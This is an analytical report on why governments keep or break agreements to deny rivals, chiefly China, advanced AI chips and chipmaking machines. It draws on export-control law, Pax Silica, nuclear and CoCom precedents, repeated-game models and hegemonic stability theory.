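# Why states keep or break agreements to deny rivals advanced AI

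## What the agreements ask of states and what counts as breaking them

Agreements to deny rivals advanced AI are promises between governments to keep certain technology away from another state. Most concern China, and most exist because the United States asked for them. They mainly cover the high-performance chips used to train and run large AI models, and the machines that make those chips. The current effort dates from 7 October 2022, when the US Department of Commerce barred the sale of high-end AI chips to anyone operating in China. American firms do not make everything a Chinese chip industry needs, so Washington has since tried to get other governments to restrict their firms too. Several have, though usually by less than Washington wanted, and little of what they promised is public.

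States play four roles in these agreements. A supplier state has firms that make the restricted goods and a government that has promised to keep them from the rival. The main suppliers besides the United States are the Netherlands and Japan. An importing state may buy the goods if it promises not to pass them on. The restricted state is the rival. The dominant state, or "hegemon" in international relations, has enough market, technological and military power to reward or punish the others. For now, that is mostly the United States.

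### Why chips, and how a government restricts them

An AI system needs algorithms, data and computing power. Algorithms and data are easy to copy, share and steal, as Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager observe in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (2024). Computing power comes from physical objects, and only a handful of firms can carry out several of the steps in their production. Such a step is called a chokepoint, because whoever controls it can cut others off. The Dutch company ASML is the clearest example in *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, a survey of export law by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). ASML is the only supplier of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns, and nobody makes cutting-edge AI chips without them. CSIS also cites an estimate by the consulting firm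 Accenture that the inputs to a typical chip may cross borders 70 times or more before the chip reaches its buyer. Many governments therefore have a chance to stop a shipment, but no single government, including the United States, can block the supply alone.

The legal tool is the export control, a law that requires a firm to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or services abroad. Some American controls apply to listed items, others to named buyers such as the Chinese company Huawei, and others to particular purposes, such as making advanced chips in China. Controls can also cover services, so an American engineer may need a licence to help a Chinese chip factory even if no American product is involved. The Foreign Direct Product Rule extends US controls to goods that foreign firms make abroad with US technology. In December 2024 the Commerce Department extended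 the rule to foreign chipmaking machines containing any chip of US origin, and defined US origin so broadly that, in CSIS's reading, effectively every chip qualifies. No American ally has a comparable rule.

Washington also keeps rewriting its controls. After October 2022, Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, sold Chinese customers slightly weaker models that Commerce judged nearly as good for training AI, so Commerce tightened the limits a year later. The latest revision covers chips in other countries' data centres, where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Under a rule that Commerce released on 16 November 2026, exporters need a licence for chips going to any data centre in the world that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced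 Computing* (2026), the duty can arise even after delivery, if a foreign data centre later starts using its installed chips for this purpose. A government that agreed in 2023 to match American restrictions could therefore be well behind them by 2026 without changing its own rules.

### Four forms of promise

The most consequential promise so far is the understanding on chipmaking equipment that the Netherlands and Japan reached with the United States in 2023. Nobody outside the governments has read it, and CSIS still calls it a "reported deal". The national rules that followed are public. The Dutch government introduced a licence requirement for previously uncontrolled machines in June 2023, and Japan announced one for 23 types of equipment the same year. It is hard to judge whether the two governments kept their word, because these rules are also the main evidence of what they promised.

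Importing states make a different kind of promise. In exchange for access to chips, they give assurances that the chips will stay where they are and serve the intended customers. The usual example is the United Arab Emirates, which has what The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) calls an AI Acceleration Partnership with Washington. The bargain works only if the United States can withhold licences. The November 2026 rule gave Washington more to withhold by introducing licence requirements for certain advanced computing items going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Much of the rule's paperwork, such as keeping records of how a data centre checks its customers, falls on companies. A company that skips it has broken American law, but that does not mean a government has broken a promise to Washington.

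Pax Silica is a political declaration. The United States launched it in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres, and six other countries signed at the start: the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 it had 25 signatories, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, another Washington think tank. Mondaq's *A Pax Silica Cheat Sheet For Business Cocktails And Other Occasions* gives 24, from the State Department's own list. The members that The National named in June 2026 include India, Qatar, the UAE, Germany and the European Union. The Netherlands joined that month. Taiwan, which dominates chip manufacturing, takes part without having signed. (The figure of 35 countries that sometimes appears in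 news coverage belongs to a separate statement on AI opportunity, for which the American official in charge, Jacob Helberg, told governments not to approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction".)

The signatories of the *Pax Silica Declaration* promised very little that anyone could break. The text contains no binding duty and does not mention China. It comes closest to export control in a sentence where the signatories acknowledge that they should help one another enforce "our respective policies" on sensitive technologies, which means each government keeps its own policies.

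Ten of the participants went a little further on 15 November 2026, when they signed the San Francisco Declaration, whose text appears in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). They defined sensitive technology as goods, software, materials and knowledge whose acquisition by "hostile actors" would, among other harms, bring a meaningful military or intelligence advantage. They called protecting it a shared endeavour and resolved to set up working groups, but listed no goods to control and set no dates. The signatories were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and the United Kingdom. The Netherlands, the home of ASML, was not among them. Signing did not exempt Singapore from US controls, as Commerce released its new licence requirement for the country one day later.

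Beijing takes the declaration more seriously than its wording might warrant. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, describes the signatories as building "an exclusive small circle" and blockading the AI supply chain.

The oldest form is the consensus regime, which survives in the Wassenaar Arrangement. Its members agree on lists of arms and dual-use goods (goods with both civilian and military uses), and each member then controls the listed goods under its own law. This design makes it nearly useless against China. Every member, including Russia, must consent to adding an item. Members can usually add items only once a year, and CSIS says the whole process can take up to three years even when it goes well. The founding document also rules out targeting China, since it says the arrangement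 "will not be directed against any state or group of states." Like-minded members have tried to work around Russia by returning to informal understandings, harmonising controls on unlisted items among themselves in an approach nicknamed "Wassenaar minus one".

### Do any agreements cover the models themselves?

No published agreement between governments appears to restrict a rival's access to AI models. An unpublished one is possible, since the chipmaking understanding is also unpublished, but there is no public evidence of one. The original Pax Silica text lists "frontier foundation models", meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models, as an area where signatories should cooperate. The San Francisco signatories' definition of sensitive technology includes "software" and "knowledge", which is broad enough to cover a model's weights (the learned numbers that make the model work). However,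 the signatories did not mention weights, and the definition does not oblige them to control exports.

The existing controls on AI models are unilateral. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department created a control on model weights as part of a wider scheme, the AI Diffusion Framework. It later announced that it would not enforce the framework, and rescinded it in November 2026. On 12 June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on two models made by the American company Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first major American use of export control law directly against AI models. As Gold reported in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic had to suspend all use by foreign nationals, including its own employees, after the discovery of what the government described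 as a way around Fable's safeguards. Commerce lifted the control on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed with the government to look for security risks and report malicious activity.

Allies who want a model also negotiate with the company that makes it. Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) describes months of wrangling before the EU's cybersecurity agency could test Mythos 5. American restrictions complicated the talks, and the agency still did not get the newer version. So states do not yet have a record of keeping or breaking promises about models, only about chips and machines.

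### Honouring, defecting, and the ground between

A government honours an agreement when it adopts the rules it agreed to, roughly on schedule, and applies them. Defection is a deliberate breach or a decision to leave the agreement. Under-implementation lies between the two and means bringing in weaker or later rules than partners expected, without openly breaking the agreement. Leakage occurs when restricted goods reach the rival through smuggling or resale, although the government did not choose to release them.

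The Dutch case shows why the label matters. ASML also makes deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines, an older type than EUV, and sells and services them in China. Members of the US Congress have proposed the MATCH Act to limit those sales and services. According to IO+'s *Netherlands joins Pax Silica amid ASML export control row* (2026), the Dutch trade minister lobbied against the bill during the same visit to Washington in which he announced that the Netherlands was joining Pax Silica.

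Suppose ASML ships a DUV machine to a Chinese factory, Dutch law permits the sale, and the United States is disappointed. The shipment alone doesn't show whether the Netherlands broke an agreement, because that depends on what it promised in 2023. If it promised to block that machine and licensed it anyway, it defected. If it promised to keep roughly in step with American rules and then adopted a narrower control list of its own, it under-implemented. If the understanding never covered the machine, the Netherlands kept its word, and the United States is asking for a new concession.

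Leakage would be another kind of case. In June 2026 the US commerce secretary told ASML that Washington feared one of its top-tier machines had ended up in China, and ASML replied that it had never shipped an EUV machine there. If a machine reached China through a third buyer, the Dutch government may have failed to enforce its export controls, but it did not choose to allow the sale.

Under-implementation is the hardest label to apply fairly, because a government may be unable or unwilling to do more. CSIS finds that allies often lack the legal tools the United States has. The EU and its member states, for instance, have no list of banned buyers outside sanctions law. But CSIS also finds that allies can generally restrict chips and equipment beyond what regimes such as Wassenaar require, as the Dutch and the Japanese did in 2023. Missing legal authority therefore only partly explains weak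 rules, and CSIS points to enforcement capacity and willingness for the rest. Counting weak rules is not enough to tell which of those two is responsible.

### The nuclear comparison

People who think about restricting AI usually look to nuclear agreements as a precedent. Under the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. In return, they keep a right to civilian nuclear technology and get a pledge from the nuclear powers to negotiate on disarmament. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks the promise not to acquire weapons through safeguards, a system of accounting, inspection and monitoring meant to reveal whether anyone has diverted nuclear material to weapons. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, an informal group of exporting states, coordinates limits on what its members sell and on what terms.

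Emery-Xu and his co-authors regard non-proliferation, together with norms on use, as the only multilateral option with a strong historical precedent for powerful military technologies. They add that AI may have features that would make such a regime less effective than it was for nuclear weapons, and that IAEA-style monitoring has applied largely to regional powers and never to great powers.

Another problem with the precedent is that the states the NPT restricts are parties to it. They let inspectors in and got something in return. China has made no such agreement on chips. It does make agreements with the United States about AI. In November 2026, the two presidents agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But that agreement concerns how a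 state uses AI, and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* lists AI chips and export controls among the disputes still open after the same meeting.

Only a state that has joined an agreement can break it. Under the NPT, the worry is that a restricted state will break its promise and secretly build a bomb, so inspectors visit that state. China has made no such promise about chips. A Chinese firm that obtains them through a front company may be breaking American law, but China is not breaking an agreement. The governments that could break their word are those of the Netherlands, Japan, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. China also gets nothing in return for being denied the technology, so it has every reason to penalize the others for complying. As the Dutch moved closer to the American controls, China's ambassador to the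 Netherlands warned that this would "not be without consequences", according to CSIS.

Agreements to deny rivals advanced AI are therefore more like suppliers' clubs than like the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The closest match is CoCom, the Coordinating Committee through which Western states restricted exports to the communist bloc from 1949 to 1994, because it bound the sellers and gave the rival no say. The Nuclear Suppliers Group also binds sellers, but many of its customers have signed the NPT and so have consented to limits of their own. The NPT is still a useful comparison for states that import chips, because a state that accepts conditions in order to get them has agreed to be restricted, much as a buyer of reactors has.

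### Three conditions, and few cases to test them on

Scholars of international cooperation have proposed several conditions under which states keep agreements like these, and this report examines three. The first is dominance, where states comply because a much stronger state can reward them for complying and punish them for refusing. The second is democracy, on the theory that leaders who answer to voters, courts and legislatures face consequences for breaking a public commitment. The third is an international organisation's ability to detect and punish cheating.

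The AI cases are poorly suited to telling these explanations apart. The United States is dominant in all of them, and none has a body with inspectors, since Wassenaar leaves control to its members and Pax Silica has so far produced only working groups. Democracy does vary, but it varies with the role a state plays. The Netherlands and Japan are democracies that supply machines, while the UAE is a monarchy that buys chips, so either fact could explain a difference in their behaviour. The democratic argument also depends on the public knowing what its government promised, and the Dutch and Japanese publics do not. Testing the explanations therefore also requires CoCom and the nuclear regime, where the conditions vary more and the record runs for decades.

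Nobody appears to have compiled a dataset of compliance with AI denial agreements or statistically analyzed one, though there may be a working paper that few people have seen. Such a dataset would be small, covering two allied suppliers in the central understanding, a few importing states and a declaration less than a year old. More cases would not remove the selection effect. States tend to join agreements they would have observed anyway, so a good record of compliance may show only that governments were careful about what they signed. Researchers have tried to measure that bias for the nuclear treaty. For AI, the evidence consists of national regulations, licensing decisions, trade figures and what officials tell reporters, and any claim about why a government acted as it did is an inference from those.

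## What a state gains and risks by selling to the rival

A supplier state that honours a denial agreement gives up export sales every year in return for a weaker rival and better relations with its partners. If it secretly lets its firms sell, it collects the revenue while the other suppliers keep refusing to sell, but its partners may find out. Game theorists analyse this choice as a repeated game, in which the same parties face the same temptation every year and can react to past events.

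### When honouring the agreement pays

The model needs five quantities:

- R is the government's yearly payoff while everyone honours the agreement.
- T is its payoff in a year when it sells secretly and the others hold back.
- P is its yearly payoff after the agreement collapses or punishment begins.
- p is the chance that its partners detect a year of secret selling.
- d is the weight it gives to next year's payoff compared with this year's, between 0 and 1.

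The payoffs include everything the government cares about, such as tax revenue, jobs, national security and its standing with allies. The interesting case is when T is larger than R and R is larger than P. If R were larger than T, the government would hold back without any agreement.

Receiving R every year forever is worth R + dR + d²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − d). Now suppose the government sells secretly for one year and then goes back to honouring the agreement unless its partners caught it. It gets T this year. From next year on it gets P forever with probability p, and R forever with probability 1 − p. Honouring pays when

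R/(1 − d) ≥ T + d × [p × P/(1 − d) + (1 − p) × R/(1 − d)]

Multiplying both sides by (1 − d) gives

R ≥ (1 − d) × T + d × p × P + d × (1 − p) × R

and collecting the terms gives

d × p × (R − P) ≥ (1 − d) × (T − R)

The left side is the expected future loss from selling, and the right side is the immediate gain, both multiplied by (1 − d). The same inequality applies to a government that plans to sell every year until its partners catch it.

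The table uses invented numbers, with T = 10 and R = 6 throughout.

| Payoff after collapse (P) | Weight on next year (d) | Yearly detection chance needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9 | about 11% |
| 5 | 0.9 | about 44% |
| 2 | 0.7 | about 43% |
| 5 | 0.7 | no detection rate suffices |

In the top row, the government gains 4 points by cheating and loses 4 points in every later year if caught, so a modest risk of detection is enough to deter it. Milder punishment quadruples the detection probability needed. In the bottom row, even certain detection doesn't deter cheating. This matters because a government can license a sale openly, which makes detection certain (p = 1), and it will do so if it is impatient enough and expects its partners to respond weakly.

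### Where the three conditions enter

A dominant state can raise R by rewarding suppliers that comply, and lower P by punishing those that don't. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which proposes a chip agreement modelled on the NPT, gives two reasons why chip-producing states go along with the current controls: they share American concern about Chinese capabilities, and they are entangled in American alliance politics. A government that fears China loses something by selling to it, so the gap between T and R would be small even without the United States. Alliance politics mainly lowers P. Either reason leads to compliance, so an observer can't tell from compliance alone which is at work.

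International organisations change p, the probability that a sale to the rival is detected, but for chips they have little to build on. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that American chip controls assume someone can verify how a buyer uses a chip after the sale and notice when it moves on through a third country, but the controls provide no way to do either. Detection also requires agreement that a sale was a breach. When the terms are unpublished, as in the 2023 understanding on chipmaking equipment, a government that its partners catch selling can say it never promised not to.

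Domestic institutions change d, since a leader who expects to lose office soon may care little about what happens to the agreement afterwards. Voters or courts can also punish a government caught breaking the agreement. If they impose a one-off loss of 10 points in the year after partners catch it, the detection chance needed in the second row of the table falls from 44% to 22%. Elections could therefore make a state either more or less likely to keep the agreement.

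### What the inequality leaves out

In the model, the supplier is the rival's only source. If another country sells a similar product, the supplier loses the revenue and the rival gets the technology anyway, so R falls. If R drops to 5 and P is also 5, the government has nothing left to lose, and no detection rate will deter it from selling. This danger is currently small for the most advanced chips. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) puts the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC's share of the main processors in AI chips at around 90 percent. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify AI agreements, finds no alternative at comparable scale to TSMC's advanced packaging, the step that joins processor and memory. According to the survey, nobody can currently build a covert factory for frontier chips either.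 But a sole supplier can charge the rival a very high price, which raises T.

A rival that is denied a product may also learn to make it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a 2024 CSIS study warning that Chinese firms are redesigning their products to avoid American parts, and a Brookings commentary arguing that the controls may speed up Chinese progress by forcing engineers to do more with less computing power. Neither argument includes an estimate of how long China would need.

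Even the prospect of the rival becoming self-sufficient weakens the agreement, however. Suppose that each year there is a 20% chance that this happens, after which the agreement no longer matters. The effective weight on next year then falls from 0.9 to 0.72, and if P is 5, no detection rate is high enough to deter a sale. The supplier would have to give up a sale today to protect a future market and a future military advantage that may both disappear.

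The risk also depends on what the supplier sells. The draft treaty would presume approval for sales of AI chips between member states, but not for sales of the machines that make them, on the grounds that a chip typically lasts only a few years and so has a relatively short effect on a country's capacity. A machine keeps producing chips, so selling one can help the rival do without suppliers sooner.

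Finally, the model assumes that a government controls what its firms do. If smugglers get chips out against its wishes, its partners may punish it for a breach it didn't choose. Suppose an honest government has a 10% chance of being punished this way each year. The agreement is then worth less to it, so in the top row of the table, the chance of punishment needed to deter deliberate selling rises from 11% to about 31%. Punishing every leak is therefore a poor way to sustain an agreement, at least when the partners can't tell smuggling from deliberate selling.

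### Do states comply because of punishment?

Many scholars of treaties think punishment matters less than the inequality implies. Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue in *On Compliance* that governments seldom break treaties on purpose. Officials have little time to reconsider every commitment, so they follow the established rule. Governments also negotiated the treaty to suit their interests, and most accept that a state ought to keep its word. Breaches more often happen because the wording is ambiguous, because governments lack the capacity to do what they promised, or because the social and economic changes the treaty requires take time. This view became known as the managerial school because it treats a breach as a problem for the parties to manage through consultation, technical help and openness.

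Iraq is an example of how export controls can fail. The nuclear supplier states had agreed not to export sensitive technology to states without nuclear weapons, and they implemented this through national export controls. Inspectors later found that Iraq's weapons programme had drawn on suppliers in the United States and West Germany, two countries that one would expect to be both willing and able to control exports. If those governments could not stop their own firms, then chip leaks from states less able to enforce controls are weak evidence of bad faith.

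A state may exploit ambiguous terms to test what its partners will tolerate. The 1972 treaty limiting missile defences required each superpower to put its early-warning radars on the periphery of its territory. The Soviet Union built some as far as 400 kilometres from the border, which was arguably still the periphery, and the United States did not react. The Soviet Union then built one at Krasnoyarsk, about 700 kilometres from the border. Chayes and Chayes report speculation that the earlier sites were a test and that American silence encouraged the later one. The unpublished understanding on chipmaking machines leaves even more room for such tests.

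Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) made the main reply in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*. They accept that compliance is generally high and enforcement is rare, but they think the managerial school has misread both facts. They imagine a school board member who counts mistakes at concerts in her own district and a rival one. Orchestras in her district rehearse 75 percent less than they used to, while the rival district has kept up its support for music. Both districts' orchestras make about the same number of mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless, overlooking the possibility that the orchestras in her district have switched to easier music. Governments also choose what they commit to, and they rarely spend years negotiating agreements that they expect to break.

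Downs and colleagues measure how demanding a treaty is by its depth of cooperation, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In their example, two countries would each charge 100 percent tariffs without a treaty, and the discount factor is 0.95. A punishment lasting two periods is enough to sustain a 5 percent tariff cut, but even a permanent punishment can sustain a cut of only about 37 percent. In the notation used above, a deeper agreement has a larger gap between T and R. If T were 6.5 instead of 10, a detection rate of about 6 percent would be enough even with the milder punishment. A government's perfect record under that shallower agreement would be almost no evidence of how it would behave under a demanding one.

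The historical evidence mostly fits this argument. The first US-Soviet agreement on strategic arms froze land-based missile launchers at existing levels, and the second allowed the number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50 to 70 percent. Most of the cuts in ozone-depleting emissions came before states had ratified the Montreal Protocol. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required more of its parties, and they broke it repeatedly. Two American aircraft carriers displaced close to 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000, and a Japanese and an Italian cruiser were each about 20 percent over their announced size. Vague wording or a lack of technical assistance cannot explain these violations.

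The awkward cases for Downs and colleagues are the arms treaties at the end of the Cold War, which made deep cuts but had no provisions for enforcement. They reply that the Soviet system whose behaviour sets the baseline no longer exists, so the cuts may be shallower than they look. That may be right, but a theory is hard to refute if its defenders can reclassify counterexamples as shallow. Chayes and Chayes, on the managerial side, have a similar problem. They cite a survey of two centuries of American foreign policy that found only forty interesting cases where a commitment was inconvenient enough to raise a serious question of compliance. They take this as a sign that deliberate violation is rare, but it could equally mean that the United States seldom promised anything inconvenient.

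States may expect punishment for breaking an agreement even when it has no enforcement clause. The political scientist Dai reads the work of Downs and his co-authors as showing that this expectation helped sustain some US-Soviet agreements. The AI agreements also lack published penalties, but a government that depends on American technology can imagine how it might be punished.

Punishment can also fall on firms. For decades, tankers discharged oil at three to more than thirty times the legal limit. From 1978, an international convention required tankers to have separate ballast tanks, and ports could detain ships that lacked the right certificate, at a cost of about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect. The managerial school credits the switch to rules that were easy to check, while Downs and colleagues credit the detentions. Both were probably necessary. For chips, the equivalent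 would be refusing licences to a data centre that can't show where its chips are, which requires less of the host government.

The existing AI agreements also differ in depth, meaning how much they require states to change what they do. Pax Silica's signatories don't have to change their export laws, so compliance will be very high and we will learn little from it. The chipmaking understanding involved three governments and led to lost sales. Downs and colleagues suspect that small groups can cooperate more deeply because they can leave out states that would often defect, but they don't know whether this trade-off between size and depth is real.

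### Would a verified AI agreement last, and how would states leave it?

Recent work on AI applies similar reasoning to a different kind of agreement, in which rival powers restrain their own AI development. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of a series on hardware-enabled guarantees, consider AI chips with a built-in processor that can prove what the chip has been used for. Two powers each get a payoff of 1 from mutual restraint. If one of them defects, both race, and losing the race is worth 0, the same as a catastrophe. Restraint is stable when

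(value of winning) × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × (defector's chance of winning) < 1

If winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent, the agreement holds as long as the first to defect has less than a 74 percent chance of winning. Fast detection keeps that chance close to 50 percent, because the other side starts racing almost immediately. If winning is worth 2, the threshold drops to about 56 percent, which leaves little margin. Aarne and Petrie add that a leader with an 80 percent chance of winning might still join. But if winning is worth 1.5, their formula requires either a catastrophe risk of about 17 percent or concessions from the other side.

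Much of that stability comes from shared fear of a catastrophe, and a supplier deciding whether to license the sale of a machine may feel little of it. Even between rivals, Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, adds the cost of monitoring and the passage of time. In the model, two powers pause AI development when one is six months behind the other. Computing power keeps doubling every six months, so the follower could catch up more quickly in secret the longer the pause lasts. It would need 12 months to reach the frozen frontier at the start, but fewer than six by month 24. Deterring cheating takes more monitoring as the time to respond shrinks, and after 18.9 months the monitoring costs more than the pause is worth. Halving the cost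 of monitoring extends that limit to 31.8 months, while doubling it rules out cooperation from the start. Gan calls the calibration illustrative, and the precise months deserve little weight. The model also counts only the resources spent on monitoring and ignores the security risk of letting a rival inspect a state's AI programme.

States can also leave an agreement legally. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveys arms control and environmental treaties and finds none that specifies when its purpose has been achieved and the treaty should end. They mainly regulate how a dissatisfied member can withdraw, often by citing "extraordinary events" and giving several months' notice. The United States left the missile defence treaty that way in 2002. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003, but many other members still don't recognise the withdrawal.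 For an AI agreement, Finke recommends a five-year term and four months' notice, because the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took around four months.

A notice period removes much of the gain from defecting, because the other members can respond before the departing state has sold or built anything. If the 2023 understanding on chipmaking equipment has no notice period, a supplier state can leave by issuing an export licence, and its partners may not find out until the equipment has shipped.

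## How a dominant state gets other states to comply

A supplier state that can leave an agreement by issuing a licence will stay only while it would lose more than it gained by leaving. The most direct way to ensure this is for one powerful state to make a believable threat to withhold something the supplier can't easily do without. The powerful state usually also offers something in return for compliance, such as money, market access or military protection. The supplier's government must then conclude that complying is in its interest, and it needs a law that lets it stop its firms from selling. If any of these conditions isn't met, the rival can still buy from them.

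The repeated game gives a rough estimate of how much a threat helps. Deterring a patient supplier that faced only mild punishment (R = 6, P = 5) required a 44 percent yearly chance of detection. A threat to withhold technology worth 3 points a year lowers P to 2 and the required chance to 11 percent. If the supplier expects Washington to carry out the threat only half the time, P averages 3.5 and the required chance is about 18 percent.

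A reward of 1 point a year, without any threat, reduces the 44 percent to 22. Its effect is limited because a supplier that cheats undetected still collects it. The dominant state also has to pay for rewards every year that they work, whereas it spends little on a threat unless the threat fails. A security guarantee is partly a reward and partly a threat, because a state that stations troops in a country can also withdraw them.

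### Does cooperation need a leader?

Hegemonic stability theory holds that cooperation depends on a dominant state. Keohane (1982), in *The demand for international regimes*, describes it as the view that strong regimes, meaning shared rules and procedures for an issue, develop more easily when one state holds most of the power. The theory grew out of the study of trade. Krasner (1976), in *State Power and the Structure of International Trade*, argued that free trade needs a leading power to create and maintain it. He applied the argument to six historical periods, and by his own account it fully explained only three.

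Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, distinguishes a benevolent version of the theory from a coercive one. The benevolent version goes back to the economist Charles Kindleberger. Webb and Krasner (1989), in *Hegemonic stability theory*, explain that Kindleberger treated a stable world economy as a public good, which benefits every country whether or not it contributes. Small countries are tempted to leave the contributing to others, so the good depends on a country large enough to gain even from providing it alone. In the coercive version, the dominant state makes the others contribute.

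Denying a rival technology resembles a public good in that every state that fears the rival gains from its weakness, including states that keep selling. But even a very generous leader can't provide this good alone if another country sells the same machine. A country that sells the rival advanced lithography machines may undo everyone else's restraint, whereas one that doesn't help patrol a sea lane only makes it slightly less safe. The coercive version therefore fits denial agreements better.

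Snidal also shows that a small group can replace a single leader. Suppose a common good costs 10 and the hegemon gains 12 from it. The hegemon pays, and other states benefit for free. If power spreads so that three states would gain 5, 4 and 3, none would pay alone, but together they would gain 12 and could share the cost. In Snidal's models, a hegemon's decline can even leave states better off overall, with a fairer distribution, than they were at the height of its power. The older theory missed this because it assumed that states can't act collectively. For chipmaking equipment, the group is only three governments, but all three would have to want to deny it to China, and Washington's pressure makes it hard to know whether they do.

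*Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups* (Gowa, 1989) reviews objections to the theory's assumptions, including the assumption that the leader supplies a public good. The objection to that assumption helps explain coercion, because Washington can cut a particular country off from American chips, software and markets, and so can make access depend on compliance.

Keohane himself argued that governments want regimes because rules save them from negotiating every case afresh and give them information about what the others are doing. In his later book *After Hegemony* (1984), he concluded that cooperation can outlast the dominance that created it, partly because keeping a regime is easier than building one. That conclusion is less reassuring for the 2023 understanding on chipmaking machines than for CoCom, which had a permanent committee and regular meetings. The 2023 understanding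 is unpublished and has no known secretariat, so it has less to offer its members once the pressure stops.

### From a commercial hub to legal reach

Much of Washington's leverage comes from networks that companies built for commercial reasons. Farrell and Newman (2019) observe in *Weaponised interdependence* that newcomers to a network tend to connect to whoever already has the most connections. A few hubs end up carrying most of the traffic, and leaving them puts a member at a disadvantage unless many others leave too. Banks created SWIFT to send each other payment instructions faster and more securely than by telegram or telex. It had about 500 users in 22 countries in 1977. By 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries and carried over 6.5 billion messages a year.

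A government with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, and cut others off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect. In the repeated game, watching raises the chance of detection and cutting others off lowers P. Both require suitable domestic law as well as a well-placed hub. The United States could get information from the internet companies in its territory, but it had no institutions for ordering them to shut another country out. It could both monitor SWIFT, which has its headquarters near Brussels, and cut others off from it, but only as long as its European allies agreed. Farrell and Newman call these two cases a plausibility probe, so they show that the mechanism can work but are little evidence of how often it does.

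The chip industry's hubs are also spread across several countries, so Farrell and Newman would expect those countries' governments to have to coordinate. Washington uses the Foreign Direct Product Rule to rely less on that coordination.

The rule applies to a foreign-made item that meets two tests. The product test covers items that are the direct product of specified American technology or software, or that come from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. The destination or user test covers items going to, for example, China or a company on a US blacklist. If an item meets both tests, its manufacturer needs a licence from the US Commerce Department, even if the item never enters the United States.

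In 2020 Commerce used the rule against Huawei, whose chips TSMC was making in Taiwan using American equipment. TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders that May and ended shipments in September. Taiwan's government did not have to promise anything or change its law. Commerce can't raid a factory in Taiwan, but it can stop American firms from supplying one with software, spare parts and servicing, and a chip factory would struggle to operate without them. Commerce can therefore enforce the rule abroad only to the extent that foreign firms depend on American technology.

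According to CSIS, the rule also closed a gap in earlier controls, "at least in theory". CSIS says Chinese firms had been using partners in other countries to get controlled American machines and spare parts without a licence.

Washington can also use the rule to bargain with allies. When Commerce extended it to more foreign chipmaking machines in December 2024, it exempted a group of countries that included the Netherlands and Japan, which already had their own controls. An ally can therefore write its own restrictions or be subject to American ones, and most governments would rather issue the licences themselves. But if the American rule would have stopped the same sale anyway, an ally gives up very little by adopting a matching rule.

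### CoCom, where allies could say no

CoCom had no treaty, and its decisions had no legal force of their own. Delegates met privately in Paris and kept lists of weapons, nuclear goods and industrial goods with military uses. Members had to agree unanimously to add an item or to grant an exception, which a member requested when one of its firms wanted to sell a listed item to a communist country. A single objection was supposed to stop the sale, although the exporter's own government had to enforce the refusal. By the late 1970s the United States was asking for more exceptions than any other member.

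In the early years of the embargo on the Soviet bloc, Western Europe depended heavily on American aid. The Battle Act of 1951 told the president to end aid to any country that knowingly allowed embargoed goods to reach the bloc, unless ending it would harm American security. Presidents used that exception and never cut off a country's aid under the act. They had good reason, since losing aid would have weakened allies against the Soviet Union, but the allies could see that the threat was unlikely to be carried out.

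In 1957 Britain openly defected from one part of the CoCom agreement while staying in the rest. During the Korean War, CoCom's members had restricted about 200 more items for China than for the Soviet Union. The British government wanted the trade and thought the extra restrictions were pointless, because China could get the same goods through Moscow. In May 1957 it announced that it would apply the Soviet list to China, and most other members soon followed. The United States objected and kept its own total embargo on China, but it did not punish Britain.

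In 1982 Washington punished its allies' firms for supplying a pipeline to carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. After Poland's communist government imposed martial law in December 1981, President Reagan barred American companies from supplying oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. The following June he extended the ban to their foreign subsidiaries and to European firms that made turbine parts under American licences, an early version of what the Foreign Direct Product Rule does now. None of this equipment was on CoCom's lists. France ordered an American company's local subsidiary to deliver its compressors, and Margaret Thatcher's government used a 1980 law to forbid British firms to obey the ban. Washington cut several of the firms off from American oil and gas technology. It lifted the sanctions in November 1982 in return for little more than joint studies of East-West trade, and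 the Soviet Union finished the pipeline.

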